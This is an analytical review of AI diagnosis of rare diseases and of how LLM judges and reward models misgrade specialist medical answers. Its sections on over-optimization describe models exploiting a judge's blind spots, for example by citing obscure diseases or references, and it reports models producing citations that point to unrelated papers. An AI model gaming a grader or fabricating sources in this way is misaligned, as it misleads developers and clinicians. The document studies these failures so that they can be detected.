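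The finished procedure starts from the patient's most specific features, collects candidate genes and gathers evidence for and against each disease. If confidence is low or some symptoms remain unexplained, the model must search again for diseases that are newly described or poorly indexed. Before it finishes, it must compare its top-ranked diagnosis with rarer diseases that fit the specific features better. These two steps directly address searches that end too early and rankings that favour common diseases.

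On 1,243 cases from two public collections, liteOdyssey ranked the correct disease first in 59.3%, compared with 26.5% for the underlying model working from memory. The gain was almost the same for the 679 diseases absent from development, so it did not come simply from storing answers to the practice cases.

liteOdyssey helped much less with patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose doctors could not find a diagnosis. Even after Nguyen and colleagues adapted the procedure using 50 of the network's cases, it put the right disease first for 20.4% of 515 patients, compared with 16.7% without it. Physicians who did not know which system had produced each answer preferred liteOdyssey's by a modest margin.

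### OGCaReBench and the value of the right document

*When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents OGCaReBench, a set of 639 questions about patients whom standard medical guidelines do not cover. The benchmark is designed to separate a model's recall from its ability to use the relevant literature. Each question comes from a published case report, an article in which doctors describe an unusual patient. The answer may be a diagnosis, a test or a treatment.

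They began with 53,617 freely available reports and kept those published after 2022 that other articles had rarely cited. A low citation count suggested that the problem was still rare and not yet covered by a guideline. They drew 1,500 reports at random from the 28,219 that remained. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then turned the suitable ones into questions. Each question describes the patient's case up to the decisive moment, states which standard options are unavailable, and asks what to do next. The correct answer is what the doctors in the report did.

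A second model, Claude 4 Opus, disguised the cases by changing details such as the patient's age, replacing medical terms with synonyms and adding unrelated illnesses, while leaving the correct answer unchanged. Finally, eight physicians rated every question and answer from 1 to 5 for realism and correctness. Only the 639 pairs rated 4 or 5 were kept.

GPT-5.2 did best when the models answered from memory, with 56% accuracy. The best of three specialised medical models reached only 42%, so extra medical training did not make up for a weaker general model. When Lee and colleagues let the models consult the full collection of reports through a search program, accuracy rose to as much as 82%, again for GPT-5.2.

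The 82% result comes from a test in which the collection included the report behind each question, whereas a doctor with a new patient can't be sure that the literature contains the answer. Even with the right report in the collection, most of the 15 search programs tested ranked it first no more than half the time. Two research agents, one from OpenAI (53.5%) and DR Tulu (19.9%), did worse than GPT-5.2 did from memory.

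When Lee and colleagues skipped the search and gave each model the correct report, the models still made many mistakes. For four leading general models, more than 40% of these errors came from doing a different task from the one set. They combined several treatments, or went on to later steps, when the question called for a single next step. Some smaller medical models more often failed to extract the answer from the report.

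Some of those errors may be due to harsh grading. An answer that included the correct step counted as wrong if it did not make that step the main recommendation, even though a doctor might have found the answer useful. GPT-5.2 also wrote the questions and graded the answers, which could have raised its own score, although physicians agreed with 93% of a sample of its grades.

### Real hospital records

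A case report's author already knows the diagnosis and tends to emphasise the findings that led to it. Eiz AlDin and colleagues argue that tests built from such reports are too tidy. They also criticise tests built from hospital billing codes, which miss many rare diseases because more than half of the diseases in Orphanet have no direct equivalent among the codes.

The MIMIC-RD test uses ordinary hospital notes. It began with a sample of 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a large research database of hospital records, and software found possible rare diseases in 223 of them. Four medical students checked each mention, and at least three had to agree that the patient had the disease. This left 145 patients with 120 different rare diseases among them. The software extracted an average of 128 features per patient from their discharge summaries, roughly ten times as many as in earlier tests.

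Each model received a patient's features and had to name the ten most likely rare diseases. The best of the five, Meta's Llama 3.3, included the right one for 35% of patients and ranked it first for 19%. Some patients had more than one disease. Llama 3.3's top-ten rate was 40% when each disease was counted separately, compared with 26% for OpenBioLLM, a medical version of an earlier Llama model.

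Eiz AlDin and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor ranking. They argue that the relevant information was available because nearly every patient had at least one feature that Orphanet lists for their disease. This is weak evidence, since a single feature may fit many other diseases. Their more informative finding is that patients whose disease a model found had far more of its documented features than patients whose disease it missed, so the models did best on typical cases.

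All five were open models that anyone can download, and stronger models might score much higher. The low scores may also reflect the data, because a discharge summary records everything that happened in hospital. If a patient with a rare muscle disease came in with pneumonia, many of the 128 features would describe the pneumonia, and even an expert might not guess the muscle disease from the list.

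### Microsoft's results on very hard cases

The strongest recent results come from the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Microsoft described in *Science* in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that MAI-DxO has to ask for information, whereas most medical AI systems receive it all at once. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient, choose tests and revise their hypotheses as results come in.

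EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists working alone. A hospital would normally pass such difficult cases to specialists or a team, and the study included neither. The 83% is still impressive, but it does not show that the system is better than the people who would handle these patients. Microsoft is planning a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

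According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the study's own data show that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, though the panel of simulated experts added to it. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. In a separate study in *Science*, o1, an older general model from OpenAI, consistently outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

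### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | What the system works from | What counts as correct | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGCaReBench | A written question, with or without retrieved case reports | The step the original doctors took | 56% from memory, up to 82% with reports |
| MIMIC-RD | About 128 features from a discharge summary | The disease is among ten guesses | 35% of patients |
| liteOdyssey, public cases | Features from curated cases, plus medical databases | The disease is ranked first | 59% |
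| liteOdyssey, Undiagnosed Diseases Network | Features of real patients, plus medical databases | The disease is ranked first | 20% |
| MAI-DxO, complex cases | Answers and test results, as requested | The expected diagnosis | 83% |

This table can't be used to rank the systems, because MIMIC-RD and the MAI-DxO study differ in the strength of the models, the kind of patient, the information available and whether the system could ask for more. Any of these differences could account for a large part of the gap between 35% and 83%.

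The two liteOdyssey rows are easier to compare because the system is nearly the same in both, apart from a slightly older model and the adapted procedure for the network's patients. Its score on the network's patients was about a third of its score on public cases. Part of the drop must be because the network's cases are harder, since it only takes people whom ordinary medicine has failed to diagnose. The public cases may also be too easy, because they come largely from published articles and liteOdyssey can search the medical literature. It may sometimes have found an article about the patient it was diagnosing.

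Language models may also have read a published case during training. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities, and 84% of the models did worse on cases posted after their training data ended. The training data may have included answers to the older cases, or the newer cases may have required new medical knowledge that the models lacked. Disguising the cases, as Lee and colleagues did, should make models less likely to benefit from answers in their training data, but it doesn't rule this out.

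MAI-DxO did about as well on the journal's very hard cases as on typical emergencies, while the physicians did noticeably worse on the hard ones. Rare diseases may be less difficult for a strong model than for a generalist. But the journal's cases are carefully worked up and written by experts, which could offset their difficulty. Testing the strongest current models on rare diseases in ordinary, messy records would help settle this.

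### What this means for a learned judge

A judge built on one of these models may reach the wrong verdict even when it has the relevant facts or can look them up. The clearest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who compared setups step by step on 150 cases. They could not link the diseases in these cases to Orphanet, which suggests the diseases were new or poorly indexed. Working from memory, GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first in 6.0% of cases, and a better prompt did not help (4.7%). Access to medical databases and literature raised the figure to 30.7%, and the full expert procedure raised it to 60.7%.

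On these cases, instructions for using the sources raised the score about as much as the sources themselves did. The full procedure also included some specialised tools, so better reasoning may not explain all of the second increase. On a larger set of 573 cases, access to sources accounted for most of the gain, raising the score from 10.1% to 48.7%, and the full procedure raised it to 56.4%. How much a judge gains from a reference text alone probably depends on how hard the text is to find and interpret.

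Yan and colleagues found a similar mixture of causes. Between 35% and 48% of the models' failures came from not applying medical knowledge correctly to the particular patient, but looking up current information helped the models recover much of the performance they had lost on newer cases.

A proposed answer helps the grader more when it is right. If an AI system correctly diagnoses HHT, the grader only has to check that the disease fits. But if the system's answer is fragile capillaries, the grader has to come up with HHT on its own, which requires listing alternatives, a skill that Rao and colleagues found to be weak. A grader may therefore be better at confirming a correct rare diagnosis than at catching the more usual mistake, a wrong diagnosis of a common condition. A developer who tested the grader only on correct rare diagnoses would greatly overestimate how well it performs.

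## How reward models and AI graders misjudge specialist cases

A judge may get a specialist case wrong because it lacks the knowledge to assess a rare diagnosis. Other errors come from how developers train a reward model and who labels its data, or arise when a grader reads an answer. Training another model against the judge can make errors worse. Researchers have measured several of these mechanisms, though seldom on rare cases.

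### Ten comparisons in a thousand

Training a reward model means reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit people's recorded preferences. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, give the standard formula:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The sum runs over all N comparisons, and each term is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. Dividing by N gives every comparison the same weight, whether it concerns influenza or a disease with forty known patients.

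Suppose 10 of 1,000 comparisons are specialist cases, and the model learns to prefer the answer that follows the standard guideline. This is right on 98% of the 990 common comparisons, or about 970, and on 2 of the 10 specialist ones, so overall accuracy is 97.2%. Learning the 8 exceptions would raise accuracy by only 0.8 points, to 98.0%. Halving the errors on common cases would raise it by a full point, so a developer trying to improve overall accuracy would sensibly do that first.

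The habit also makes the model overconfident in specialist cases. If the model has learned only this habit, it minimizes its loss by predicting a 97.2% preference for the standard answer every time, which takes a lead of about 3.5 points. This makes it perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 comparisons, but it gives the standard answer the same lead in the specialist cases, where that answer is right only 20% of the time.

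Real reward models can learn more than one habit. They are large enough to memorise eight exceptions, and training pushes them to do so, because in this example the loss is about 3.6 for a confident error and only 0.03 for a confident success. But memorising exceptions for eight different diseases may not help with a ninth. Although AI graders often have no such training, developers who choose a grader by its average agreement with people weight the cases in the same way.

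A judge of rare cases has to notice when the details of a prompt make the usual answer wrong. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested a similar ability with ordinary questions. They had language models write four answers to each question in different styles, then write new prompts that each suited only one of the answers. For instance, a question about armed robbery became a request either for a precise legal definition or for an explanation to use with teenagers at a safety workshop.

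The best of the 24 reward models tested preferred the suitable answer in 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best score for picking it out of all four answers was 49%, where guessing would give 25%. The answers differed mostly in style, so the result bears on rare cases only indirectly. But it shows reward models failing to adjust to a prompt even when the adjustment requires no specialist knowledge.

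Le and colleagues changed the dataset instead. To imitate people supervising a system more capable than they are, they had a small model trained on human preferences label comparisons for a larger model to train on. They then tested the larger model on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as harmlessness. In one case, it beat the small model by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another. The training method they proposed as a remedy usually helped, but one larger model trained with it still scored 2.61 points below the small model on an unfamiliar dataset.

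Those datasets differed in their prompts, writing style and labelling rules. The study did not vary how rare the subjects were, so it supports only the narrower point that success on held-out examples from one dataset may not carry over to another. For a reward model trained on general medical questions, a question about a rare metabolic disorder could easily be a larger change than the one between those datasets.

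### Labels from people outside the specialty

The example assumes that the labels on the 10 specialist comparisons are correct. Suppose instead that the labellers are generalists who follow the standard guideline and mark the standard answer as better in all 10. The habit now appears to be right 98.0% of the time. A model that judged every specialist case correctly and matched the habit on the common ones would score 97.2%. Training would therefore push the model towards the labellers' mistakes, and its score on the developer's test would rise.

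*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could happen. It tests medical judges on 1,026 questions about images from 13 organ systems, including tissue samples that a pathologist would normally read. Three general practitioners with four to five years' experience provided the labels by choosing the better of two answers. Ding and colleagues checked 84 of the uncertain cases and report that at least two of the three doctors agreed every time, which is bound to happen when three people choose between two options. They also report complete agreement on most of the qualities they asked about, which is more informative, but three generalists can agree and still be wrong about a tissue sample.

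Studies of LLM judges in healthcare usually use few human experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies, 13 of which used no human experts. The other 36 used a median of three, and three experts can cover only a few specialties.

Even a specialist's label may not teach the reward model to recognize a wrong diagnosis. If both answers about the patient with undiagnosed HHT, the inherited blood-vessel disorder, blame the nosebleeds on fragile capillaries, the specialist can only choose the less bad one. The loss depends on the gap between the two scores, so the effect of the shared mistake cancels out. The model learns about tone or advice from the comparison, but not about the diagnosis.

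### Answers that look well sourced

A judge that cannot check an answer's content may still reward the features that usually go with good content, such as fluency, confidence and the appearance of careful sourcing. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) tested this on rare diseases in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*. They chose three pairs of neuromuscular diseases that look alike at first but develop differently: myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton syndrome, Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy, and Guillain-Barré syndrome and CIDP, a longer-lasting disease of the nerves. The test had 36 written scenarios about diagnosis, progression or treatment, 12 for each pair, and a neuromuscular specialist revised 22 of them.

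OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered each scenario first from memory, then with passages from reference texts and research abstracts, and then with a database that linked each medical fact to a numbered record in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Only the database answers gave sources that readers could trace. From memory, GPT-4.1 gave just two PubMed numbers across the 36 scenarios, and both belonged to papers in unrelated fields.

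Three AI graders scored the 108 answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including verifiability (how well a reader could trace the claims to published sources). In a second round, they also received an audit of the citations, which showed whether each cited paper existed, what its title was and whether it concerned the right diseases. Neurologists scored the answers without knowing which came from memory and which from the database.

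| How GPT-4.1 answered | AI graders, no audit | AI graders, with audit | Senior neurologist | Trainee neurologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 4.34 | 1.38 | 2.35 | 3.03 |
| With text passages | 4.58 | 1.43 | not scored | not scored |
| With the database | 4.59 | 4.65 | 4.00 | 3.69 |

Without the audit, the graders rated answers that had almost no checkable sources about as highly as answers full of them. Their agreement with one another was slightly worse than chance (−0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With the audit, agreement rose to 0.89, and the graders scored the two kinds of answers very differently. Missing information was clearly the main problem. But the audit came close to supplying the scores itself, and with it the graders rated the answers from memory much more harshly than the neurologists did.

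Ahmed and colleagues conclude that AI graders cannot detect fabricated citations without outside data. Their evidence that such citations are a danger comes from a separate test, in which they told three models to cite a PubMed number for every claim. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 577 numbers. Only 15% led to relevant papers, while 79% led to real papers in unrelated fields, which a quick check that the paper exists would not catch. The graders did not score these answers, so it is unknown how many of the wrong citations they would have caught. In the answers the models wrote from memory, the graders missed the two irrelevant citations and the general lack of sources.

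The graders also ranked the answers quite differently than the neurologists did. Ahmed and colleagues compared the graders' average scores on 72 answers with the average of the senior neurologist's and the trainee's scores. Across the five qualities and both rounds, the correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.39, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship. They were highest for precision about timing, which a grader can judge by looking for ages and intervals in the text, and lowest for completeness, which requires knowing what the answer left out.

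These low correlations are partly due to the human scores. The trainee marked answers down for citing facts that specialists know by heart. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the trainee with a second senior neurologist, the correlation for verifiability was 0.73 on about 46 answers, using the scores with the audit. On safety for non-specialist users, the two senior neurologists' scores were essentially unrelated (−0.09), so a grader could hardly have matched both.

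The study was also small, with three neurologists from the same hospital, and its graders (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku) were old or inexpensive models. It included no common diseases for comparison, so it cannot show that rarity made the graders worse. Its most useful result is the effect of the audit, because the same graders scored the same text both times.

Familiar wording may also mislead AI judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier work in which AI judges favoured their own writing, partly because it was familiar to them. If that holds for medical answers, a common diagnosis in conventional language would have an advantage over a correct one that the judge has rarely seen.

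### The proposed answer as an anchor

An AI grader usually reads the proposed diagnosis before it writes a verdict, so the diagnosis can affect how the grader weighs the findings. If the answer attributes the HHT patient's nosebleeds to fragile capillaries, the grader may confirm that fragile capillaries cause nosebleeds without considering other causes.

In the experiments on residents, the misleading detail was one item in a case description. A grader may instead anchor on the answer it has to assess, which it cannot ignore. Showing the grader two answers at once adds position bias, in which the order of the answers affects the verdict. A developer can avoid position bias by having the grader score each answer separately, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* did, but the grader could still anchor on the one answer it sees.

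A small experiment by Ahmed and colleagues gives indirect evidence about anchoring. They put 15 false statements into the database evidence that GPT-4.1 used to write its answers. Its answers remained medically correct in 12 cases and were muddled in one. In the other two, it repeated the false claim. Both claims concerned treatment, and one was that corticosteroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for which they are a standard treatment.

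With only 15 cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 38%. GPT-4.1 was also writing answers rather than grading them, and a grader instructed to look for mistakes might accept fewer false claims. Still, GPT-4.1 could resist most of the false claims because its training had covered these diseases to some extent. It would presumably have resisted fewer about a disease that barely appeared in its training data.

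### Panels that make the same mistake

Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' mistakes differ. Nine models from seven developers answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct.

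Kohli converted the overlap between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if c is 0 and as one vote if c is 1. Kohli found a correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding any number of judges with the same correlation would not raise this above about 2.6.

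All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but agreement among nine independent models would have been right almost every time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all questions, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%.

People disagreed about many of these questions, and some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. The questions also needed no specialist knowledge. Shared errors may well be more common on rare diseases, because the models have probably learned from much the same small medical literature. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that 27 of their 49 healthcare studies used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges. If such a judge grades another GPT model's answer, the two may miss the same mistake, and their agreement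 will look like evidence that the answer is correct.

The best example from a specialist field comes from law. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions to three trained examiners and 26 AI judges. Everyone had the same official grading rules and model answers. The rules settled how to grade 10 of the exam answers, and on those the examiners and AI judges largely agreed.

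The other five answers were to a question for which the rules did not specify how to mark someone who reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave the disputed answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, three gave scores in between, and one was close to the strict examiner. None consistently graded as the strict examiner did, and the judges that agreed with the majority included models of every size and price.

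The strict examiner may have been wrong, so this is not clearly an error. The case still matters for rare diseases because the dissenting expert is sometimes the only one who knows the disease. A developer who selects the judge whose scores best match a panel's average will tend to reject any judge whose scores match the dissenter's.

### Training against an unreliable judge

Even if a judge's errors on rare cases are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, they don't average out under optimization, which favours answers that the judge overrates. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the winning answer is overrated by about 0.35 points on average. If the standard deviation is 1 point on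 a rare case, the average overrating rises to nearly 1.8 points.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many rounds, because it makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. This can start the over-optimization Lambert describes, in which scores keep rising after the answers stop improving. Liu (2025) proposes in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* that over-optimization happens mainly through rare cases. On this account, some circuits in reward models (groups of artificial neurons that work together) specialise in unusual inputs. Few training examples activate these circuits, so their scores are overconfident and inconsistent, and the model being trained learns to write answers that exploit those circuits.

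Liu's proposal is a hypothesis without experiments. It includes a formula in which part of the extra error on rare cases is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rare training examples, so halving that part would take four times as many examples. Liu does not derive the formula and concedes that real networks may not divide their work so neatly. Researchers could test the central idea by altering the activity of a suspected circuit and checking whether scores on rare cases change much more than scores on common ones.

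The idea that optimization exploits a judge's weak spots does not depend on these circuits. A model in training cannot choose its questions, so it can directly exploit errors on rare cases only if the developer's prompts include such cases. Even on ordinary questions, though, it could learn to mention obscure diseases or references because the judge is bad at checking them. Direct medical evidence is scarce, since only 3 of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed used a judge to train a model.

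### Agreement with experts since 2024

In tests, AI judges often agree with experts on specialist work more than these mechanisms would suggest, though an early result was discouraging. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of AI answers to 25 prompts in each field. AI judges agreed with the experts' overall preference 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, where guessing would give 50%. The prompts covered common topics such as food allergies and anxiety, and the judges were models from 2024 or earlier.

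Later results depend heavily on the task. Li, Akhtar and colleagues report agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured medical documents and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning, although the studies used different measures. In law, *AppellateGen* (2026) compared an AI judge with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases. Agreement on its one yes-or-no style category was 0.45 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Correlations on other qualities ranged from 0.45 to 0.77. The paper describes the kappa as substantial, but most researchers would call it moderate.

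Experts often disagree with one another on complex work, so low agreement with them does not necessarily mean that an AI judge is at fault. In one large medical evaluation that Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite, a panel of AI judges scored 0.47 for agreement with clinicians, while the clinicians scored 0.43 for agreement with one another. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems respond to people in crisis, reported a kappa of 0.73 between its three AI judges and individual clinicians, compared with 0.64 between clinicians.

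*DistressBench* chose those three judges as the best of 455 possible panels, which could have inflated the agreement, but it was still 0.73 on tasks held out from the selection. The paper warns against concluding that the panel is more expert than the clinicians. A majority vote of three judges averages out some of their individual noise, which a single clinician's verdict can't do.

The strongest evidence in the judges' favour comes from a hospital in Johannesburg. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had pairs of specialists review 300 real inpatient cases, agree on a diagnosis for each and score one AI system's diagnosis. Three AI judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored the same AI diagnoses, and a separate panel of doctors scored 30 of them. The AI judges' scores for diagnosis correlated at 0.68 with the specialists'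 scores, compared with 0.40 for the separate panel. For clinical reasoning, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.31.

The advantage is less certain than it looks. With only 30 cases, the doctors' 0.40 could plausibly be anything from about 0.05 to 0.66. The AI judges were also about one point stricter than the specialists on the five-point scale. On weighted kappa, which penalises differences in the scores themselves, the AI judges were barely ahead on diagnosis, 0.44 to the doctors' 0.41.

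Bassett and colleagues also checked whether the AI diagnosticians shared blind spots. They asked the hospital study's most senior panels to decide 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the specialists. Nine of the ten AI systems scored higher against the panels' diagnoses than the original specialists did, two of them clearly so. The senior doctors had seen both sides' diagnoses, which may have influenced them, and the AI judges did the scoring. Even so, when several models contradict an expert in a hard case, the expert may be wrong.

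These results are much weaker evidence about rare diseases. The patients were on general adult and children's wards and had conditions such as stroke and hepatitis B. More importantly, the AI judges received the specialists' diagnosis along with the answer they had to score, so they could succeed by checking whether the two diagnoses matched, much as the graders in the neuromuscular study succeeded once they had the citation audit. A judge checking a new answer about a rare disease usually has no expert diagnosis to compare it with.

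## Testing a judge on rare cases

A judge that agrees with specialists about stroke and hepatitis B may still fail on a disease few doctors have seen, and that failure will barely change its average score across all cases. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification in a 2020 paper on medical imaging. One of their examples was software that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors had already treated many of the patients with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. The software did well on those patients but much worse on untreated ones, who needed the diagnosis most.

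In their experiments, performance on medically important subgroups could differ by more than 20%. The weak subgroups tended to be uncommon, badly labelled, hard to tell apart by eye, or linked to a misleading cue such as the drain. Rare diseases often have several of these problems at once. The paper studied image classifiers, not learned judges, but the remedy for both is to divide the test cases into groups and measure performance on each.

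### Defining the groups before seeing results

A developer should define the groups of cases in writing before running the judge. Otherwise they can easily find a weakness that isn't there, or redraw the groups until a real weakness disappears. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on every kind of disease, and the developer tests it on 20 groups of 30 cases. There is about a 78% chance that at least one group will score 80% or lower by chance. An unexpected weak group is still worth testing again, but on new cases.

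Dividing rare diseases by prevalence, with a separate group for the very rarest, keeps the more common ones from dominating the result. But it misses common diseases that present so strangely that only a specialist would recognise them. *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes case reports about rare diseases, along with a set of published reports for testing it. It allows for such presentations by using four categories: a rare disease, a presentation nobody had described before, an unusual presentation of a known disease, and a standard case.

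At least two reviewers checked each report's category, and they agreed 87% of the time before discussion. Chu and colleagues removed the 18 of 602 reports that failed this check rather than relabeling them. This makes the groups cleaner, but it may also remove borderline cases that are especially hard for a judge.

### Finding the cases

Case reports are the easiest source, but they are tidied up for publication, and a language model may have been trained on them. Registries, which are databases of patients with a particular disease, include ordinary patients as well as striking ones, but they often hold a fixed list of facts and leave out the doctor's notes. Specialists' own files have the notes and often the outcome. The developer needs permission to use them and should ask for every patient seen over a set period, because a specialist asked for "some examples" will probably pick memorable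 ones.

The developer can also alter a known case. Suppose a patient has HHT, the inherited blood-vessel disorder, and the notes mention red spots and a family history. "Fragile capillaries" is then a wrong answer. If the developer removes both details from the notes, it becomes a reasonable first guess, so the judge's verdict should change.

Altering medical concepts can greatly reduce a judge's agreement with human annotators. In a study described by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether medical concepts were valid. Its agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones. A specialist should confirm that each altered case still makes medical sense. Testing a judge on five versions of one patient's case also gives much weaker evidence than testing it on five different patients.

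Each case needs answers for the judge to assess, and these should include some wrong ones. The most useful wrong answer is usually the common misdiagnosis.

Some cases should be used only for the final test, not to adjust the judge. In *AI CONSILIUM*, a study of second opinions written by AI, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) split 300 difficult published cases into 110 for physicians' ratings and for calibrating an AI judge, and 190 for comparing eight AI systems. Testing the judge would also require physicians' ratings on held-out cases. If a developer keeps revising a rubric until the judge matches 110 sets of ratings, that match proves very little.

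### Getting verdicts from specialists

Where no genetic test or similar result settles a case, specialists in the disease should give their verdicts independently, without seeing the judge's.

*A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) provides some evidence of what can go wrong with less qualified reviewers. GPT-4, now a very old model, compared 246 pairs of summaries of medical questions, answers and conversations, choosing the better summary in each pair or declaring a tie. Four medical experts did the same, and two people without medical training made joint decisions on the three simpler sets of text.

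On those simpler sets, GPT-4 agreed with the untrained pair 64% of the time and with the experts' majority verdict 51% of the time. The experts and the untrained pair agreed only 38% of the time. When GPT-4 and the untrained pair both disagreed with the experts, it was often because of fluency or surface detail, while the experts cared more about clinical accuracy. A developer who relied on the untrained reviewers would have rated GPT-4 more highly as a judge than the experts' verdicts justified.

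Specialists' time is scarce, so it helps to have a program grade whatever it can. Nguyen and colleagues scored their diagnostic system, liteOdyssey, with an AI judge and also with a program that compared disease identification numbers. On one set of 370 cases, the judge accepted 217 of the top-ranked diagnoses and the program accepted 207. The judge may have recognised legitimate synonyms or been too lenient. A specialist could find out by reading only the cases on which the two methods differed.

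### Sampling rare cases more heavily

Suppose a judge has assessed 10,000 cases, of which 200 are rare, and specialists have time to review 200. A random sample of 200 would include only about four rare cases, and specialists would have to review about 5,000 cases to find 100 rare ones this way. The developer should instead randomly select 100 of the rare cases and 100 of the common ones.

| Group | Cases | Reviewed | Judge agreed with specialists | Cases each review represents |
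|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,800 | 100 | 92 | 98 |
| Rare | 200 | 100 | 60 | 2 |

Pooling the two rows gives 152 out of 200, or 76%. That is a poor estimate of overall agreement, because rare cases make up half of the sample but only 2% of the judge's work. The developer has to weight each group by its real share:

0.98 × 92% + 0.02 × 60% = 91.4%

This estimate is correct but almost useless for rare cases. The overall figure would have been 90.2% if the judge had been wrong on every rare case and 92.2% if it had been right on all of them. That two-point difference is smaller than the chance variation in the sample of common cases, which is about five points either way. The developer should therefore report the 92% and the 60% separately, and give the overall figure only alongside them.

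The calculation assumes that the developer can tell which cases are rare before specialists review them. But a patient with undiagnosed HHT, whose notes mention only fragile capillaries, would end up in the common group. Suppose the specialists find one such case among the 100 they review from that group, and the judge got it wrong. It represents 98 cases, so the estimated number of rare cases rises from 200 to 298. The judge is still right on an estimated 120 of them, so its agreement on rare cases falls from 60% to about 40%.

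An estimate that one patient can move so far is very uncertain. But the example shows that missed rare cases in the common group can matter more than anything found in the rare group. Sorting cases by symptoms as well as by recorded diagnosis should reduce the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues used this kind of sampling to check their AI judge on the 515 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. They grouped the patients by a strict measure of whether the diagnoses were right and by the judge's confidence, then selected 120 for physicians to review. They weighted each patient by the inverse of the chance of selection, so a patient with a one-in-ten chance would count as ten patients.

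For each of the 120 patients, two physicians scored one answer from liteOdyssey and one from the underlying model alone, without knowing which was which. After weighting, they found the exact diagnosis in 31.8% of liteOdyssey's answers and 26.6% of the model's. The AI judge had scored the answers for all 515 patients and found the right diagnosis among the top five in 31.8% of liteOdyssey's and 25.6% of the model's.

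The totals are very close, although mistakes in opposite directions could cancel out. On individual answers, the physicians agreed with the judge 86–87% of the time when its confidence was high and less often otherwise. As in the Johannesburg study, the judge had been given the correct diagnosis, so these results are weak evidence of its own knowledge of rare diseases.

Scores for separate groups can mislead if no specialist has checked them. In the study by Chu and colleagues, four AI judges scored both AI-written reports and published reports written by people. The human reports averaged 83 out of 100 for COVID-19 and 71 for ultra-rare diseases. The scores alone don't show whether the reports on ultra-rare diseases are worse or the judges mark down medicine they don't recognise.

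### How much thirty cases can show

For many rare groups, even 100 cases are out of reach. Suppose a judge agrees with specialists on 24 of 30 cases, or 80%. By the usual 95% standard, a true agreement rate p is compatible with this result if

|0.80 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/30)

This holds for values of p from about 63% to 90%, so the judge could be wrong on anywhere from a tenth to more than a third of such cases. For the 60 out of 100 in the sampling example, the range is 50% to 69%, which is still wide but well below the 85% to 96% range for the common cases.

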